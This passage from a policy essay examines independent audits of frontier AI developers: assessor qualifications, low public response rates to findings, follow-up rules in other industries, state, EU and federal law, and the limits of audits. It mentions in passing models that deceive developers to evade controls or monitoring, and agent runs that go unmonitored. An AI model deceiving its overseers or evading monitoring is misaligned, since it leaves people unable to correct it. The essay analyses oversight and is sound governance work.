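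Their interest matters most when the accreditor decides which qualifications to require. Assurance firms have long experience of checking records and controls, while groups such as METR and Apollo know more about how models behave. An accreditor that required years of traditional audit experience might exclude the people most likely to find a deceptive model. Requiring only published AI research might admit people who had never traced a document to its source. The accreditor could avoid favouring either group by giving every applicant the same practice case with planted faults and accrediting those who found and reported them.

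## What makes a developer accept assessment and act on the findings?

Even an independent, well-qualified and honest assessor changes nothing if the developer ignores its findings. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler searched for companies' responses to outside findings. They found no adequate public response to 86% of the findings they classed as significant risks.

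They started with 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the researchers narrowed down:

- They classed 211 as adverse. These were test results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.
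- Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific remedy in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and said that it was responding to the finding. Companies had done this for 25 of the 179 findings.

The study's main limitation is that it counts a fix as no response if the company keeps the fix private or doesn't credit the finding. Companies sometimes have a good reason for keeping fixes private, since describing a repaired filter can help attackers find another weakness. A count of public responses will often miss fixes like those OpenAI said it had made after METR and Redwood tested its monitoring.

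The 86% is therefore an upper limit on the share of significant findings that companies ignored. If they had fixed half of the 154 without saying so, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. The study also covers only published findings, so it leaves out any that a company persuaded an assessor to withhold or fixed before the report appeared. But neither customers nor the next assessor can rely on a fix that nobody mentions.

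DeAngelo's formula covers only the chance that an assessor finds and reports a problem. Estimating how many problems get fixed also requires multiplying by the chance that the company acts on the report. Take the earlier example of an assessor that finds half of a company's problems and reports 95% of those. If the company acts on only 14% of the reported problems, it fixes fewer than 7% of all its problems. Finding every problem would raise that share to 13%, while persuading the company to act on half of the reports would raise it to 24%.

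Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

### How other industries follow up

The study also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for access, responses, repairs, verification and follow-up, like those in the other industries. Three American examples show how such procedures work:

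- The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order anyone to change anything. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, however, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.
- Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list the faults they find at a drug factory. The manufacturer has 15 working days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The FDA publishes these letters, and it can refuse to approve drugs made at the factory.
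- When the PCAOB criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months. It publishes the criticism only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then.

The FDA can keep a product off the market, while the transportation board relies on publicity and argument. In both cases, there is a deadline for a response and someone reads it. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but it cannot make the company fix anything.

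The PCAOB's rule would suit AI safeguards particularly well, because it keeps a weakness secret while the company fixes it but still gives the company a reason to hurry. Its twelve-month deadline would be too long, though, since a developer may have replaced the model by then.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable rule. The Illinois Senate passed the rule 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

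| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Auditors of AI systems | Mainly the same large developers as in Illinois | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
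| What is assessed | Whether the developer followed its own framework and the act's rules on disclosure | Risks and controls, if someone commissions an audit | Catastrophic risks, by the developer itself | Systemic risks, by the developer and, under the Code, usually by outsiders too |
| Who may assess | A competent third party with no financial stake in the developer, or the developer in it | Verifiers that the state designates; the state also registers auditors | No outsider needed | Qualified independent evaluators; the European Commission can also appoint experts |
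| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted audit report, within 30 days | The state's criteria for verifiers | The framework and summaries of the developer's assessments | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | For a verifier, loss of its designation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
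| Start | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also disclose its methods and conflicts of interest.

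The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good. A developer that sets its danger thresholds too high but follows its framework faithfully could pass. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the act does not require the developer to adopt them. The main legal pressure comes from another clause, which prohibits a large developer from violating its own framework. If an auditor reports that the developer skipped a required test, the state's attorney general has evidence for a lawsuit.

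Even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, although the developer must describe and explain each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The Illinois General Assembly also let developers choose and pay their auditors. It banned fees that depend on the result but did not require rotation or cooling-off periods.

Illinois's penalties are small. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of up to $1 million, about the minimum price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-2 audit. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. Developers in Illinois will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

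In California, SB 813 sets up a system of designated verifiers, called independent verification organisations, but explicitly does not require developers to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state must develop criteria for verifiers with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can withdraw a designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

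California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any. New York's amended law is similar. The state's legislature had originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template, to which Illinois added an audit requirement.

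The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate their models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none.

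Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, the second exception could matter a lot. Developers must send any reports from outside evaluators to the Commission's AI Office but needn't publish them in full. Signing is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the act.

### Federal orders and bills

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary review. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models. PPC Land reports that a draft proposed a 90-day review, which the signed order cut to 30 days after industry objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

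Three months later, outsiders still could not read the review's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish them. Tech Policy Press contrasts this secrecy with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies work from published criteria and courts or journalists can eventually examine the records. A secret review may find dangerous flaws, but the public can't learn whether it did or what the developer changed as a result.

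Two bills in Congress would make assessment compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process, Rubio-Licht reports. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

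A federal law could also replace the Illinois rules. Illinois will let developers follow federal requirements instead of its own, but only if the federal requirements include independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

### What developers have promised

Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, developers promise to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether those controls work. Desai explains that internal teams are supposed to deal with the risks they identify, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's responses. Such a committee could be more useful than anything in the Illinois act if it insisted on written answers to every serious finding. But the Accord doesn't define who counts as a qualified or independent assessor, so two companies could both claim to have kept their promise after assessments of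 very different rigour.

Developers' safety frameworks also have clauses on outside review, most of which leave the decision to the developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provides for outside tests of a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Much the same conditions apply to having outsiders try to break its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 is firmer, requiring outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and did so that month when it weakened its pledge to pause development.

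According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), its members' internal teams usually assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders complement this work "where appropriate". None of these documents gives outsiders a way to dispute a developer's view that outside help is not appropriate.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside groups appeared in different developers' system cards.

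A developer can also accept an assessment and then block publication of the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that allow this, so that the public learns only that a review took place. Such clauses make it easier to persuade a nervous company to take part, but developers are most likely to block the reports with the worst findings. If three assessments out of ten went badly and the developers blocked those three, readers would see seven reassuring reports.

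Readers could protect themselves by treating a missing report as bad news, but only if they know the assessment happened. Assessors should therefore announce each assessment before it begins, with a date for publication.

### Buyers, investors and courts

Large customers can demand an assessment before they sign a contract. The US government already does this for cloud computing. Under its FedRAMP programme, a company generally has to let an accredited assessor test its security before it can sell cloud services to federal agencies.

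The Pentagon let contractors state for themselves that they protected sensitive data until its inspector general found in 2019 that many had not put the required protections in place. It has since written rules that phase in outside certification. Many new contracts were due to require this certification from 10 November 2026. Governments could set similar conditions when they buy frontier AI, so that a supplier would have to fix any faults the assessors found or lose the sale.

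However, a buyer's assessment covers only the product it is buying. A ministry that wants a chatbot has little reason to pay for an investigation of the developer's unreleased models, and may have few alternatives if the developer refuses. The developer may also worry about revealing confidential information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a customer learn how the model performs in the customer's own setting without seeing that information. Insurers that make an assessment a condition of cover could use the same arrangement.

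Investors have the most influence before they invest, when they can make an audit a condition of the deal. No major investor in a frontier developer appears to have announced such a condition. Shareholders of listed companies can propose a vote on whether management should commission an audit, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta control most of the votes at their companies, so other shareholders can embarrass them but can't outvote them.

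Developers can also be liable for false statements. California and Illinois both forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both states exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

An audit makes this exception harder to use. Without one, a developer that wrongly claims to monitor every run of its agents can say that it believed its own engineers. Once an auditor has told it in writing that a tenth of the runs went unmonitored, it can no longer repeat the claim in good faith. It must then fix the monitor or change the statement, and changing the statement may be cheaper.

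The same logic gives developers a reason to avoid audits. A written finding that the company ignored would be very useful to anyone who later sued it. Careful lawyers may therefore advise a company not to commission an audit unless the law requires one. This is an argument for requiring audits of every large developer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the 80 incidents in his November suit against OpenAI show an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro. No court has ruled on these allegations.

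ITPro quotes no direct reply from OpenAI to the suit. It does report that when OpenAI announced its four outside assessors that week, the company said public reports from independent assessments can give people a clearer view of how AI companies manage risks. That statement does not address whether the 80 incidents happened as Bonta describes or whether they had a common cause.

If the case goes ahead, Bonta can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath. No voluntary assessor can do that. But a court case may take years, and in the meantime OpenAI has reason to be careful about what it writes down and shows to outsiders. An attorney general also usually acts after something has gone wrong, whereas an assessor may be able to prevent it.

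Illinois's new reporting rules might not have led OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Under the act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on another company's servers met neither test.

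### Would compulsory audits become box-ticking?

Critics of compulsory audits fear that companies will buy the cheapest report that satisfies the law. New York City's experience with automated hiring tools is a warning. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires employers to have an independent auditor check these tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, nobody could tell whether the rest were breaking it or had no such tools.

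Even a company that gets its audits done may learn little from them. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have an outsider assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. Yet Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

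The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and kept the assessments, but tightened the rules for the assessor. The assessor now needs the FTC's approval and must do its own testing instead of relying mainly on what managers say. This suggests that the earlier assessments failed partly because of how the FTC had designed them. The Illinois act lets the developer choose its auditor and refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

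An audit can also shield a company from blame. Under an early version of California's SB 813, certification could have protected developers from liability when their models caused harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed this protection. Under the final law, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not decide the case.

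Voluntary assessments have gone deeper than any of these laws requires. METR's employees at Anthropic can look into risks that no legislator has thought of, while an Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework. A company that wants to know what an assessor finds is also likely to cooperate more than one that is required to admit one. If legislators set a low standard now, developers might do only what it requires.

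But the developers that most need outside assessment are probably the least likely to invite it, and those that do can later withdraw. Anthropic, for instance, could decline to renew METR's access. Government policy can be just as unstable if it depends on one president. Joe Biden's 2023 order made developers report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, then brought back a form of review 17 months later.

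The case for a legal requirement is therefore stronger, as long as it does not replace the deeper voluntary work. Illinois's audits will show from 2028 whether developers treat them as a minimum or as all they need to do. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants rules that oblige companies to fix the deficiencies testers find and make clear who is responsible for what. The Illinois act does not directly require developers to fix what the auditor finds, so a company could publish an unfavourable report on time every year and leave most of the faults unfixed.

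To close this gap, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that the developer document what it did about each finding and why, and send this to the assessor and the body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the system and check that the repair had not broken something else. For instance, if an assessor found that one attack in ten got past a filter, the developer might retrain the filter. The assessor would then repeat the old attacks, try new ones, and check that the filter still let harmless requests through.

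This works best for faults that someone can measure again. If METR tells a developer that its argument for a model's safety is weak, the developer may honestly disagree, and a retest won't settle the disagreement. The developer could still be required to answer in writing by a fixed date, as the transportation secretary is, and to let METR publish a reply.
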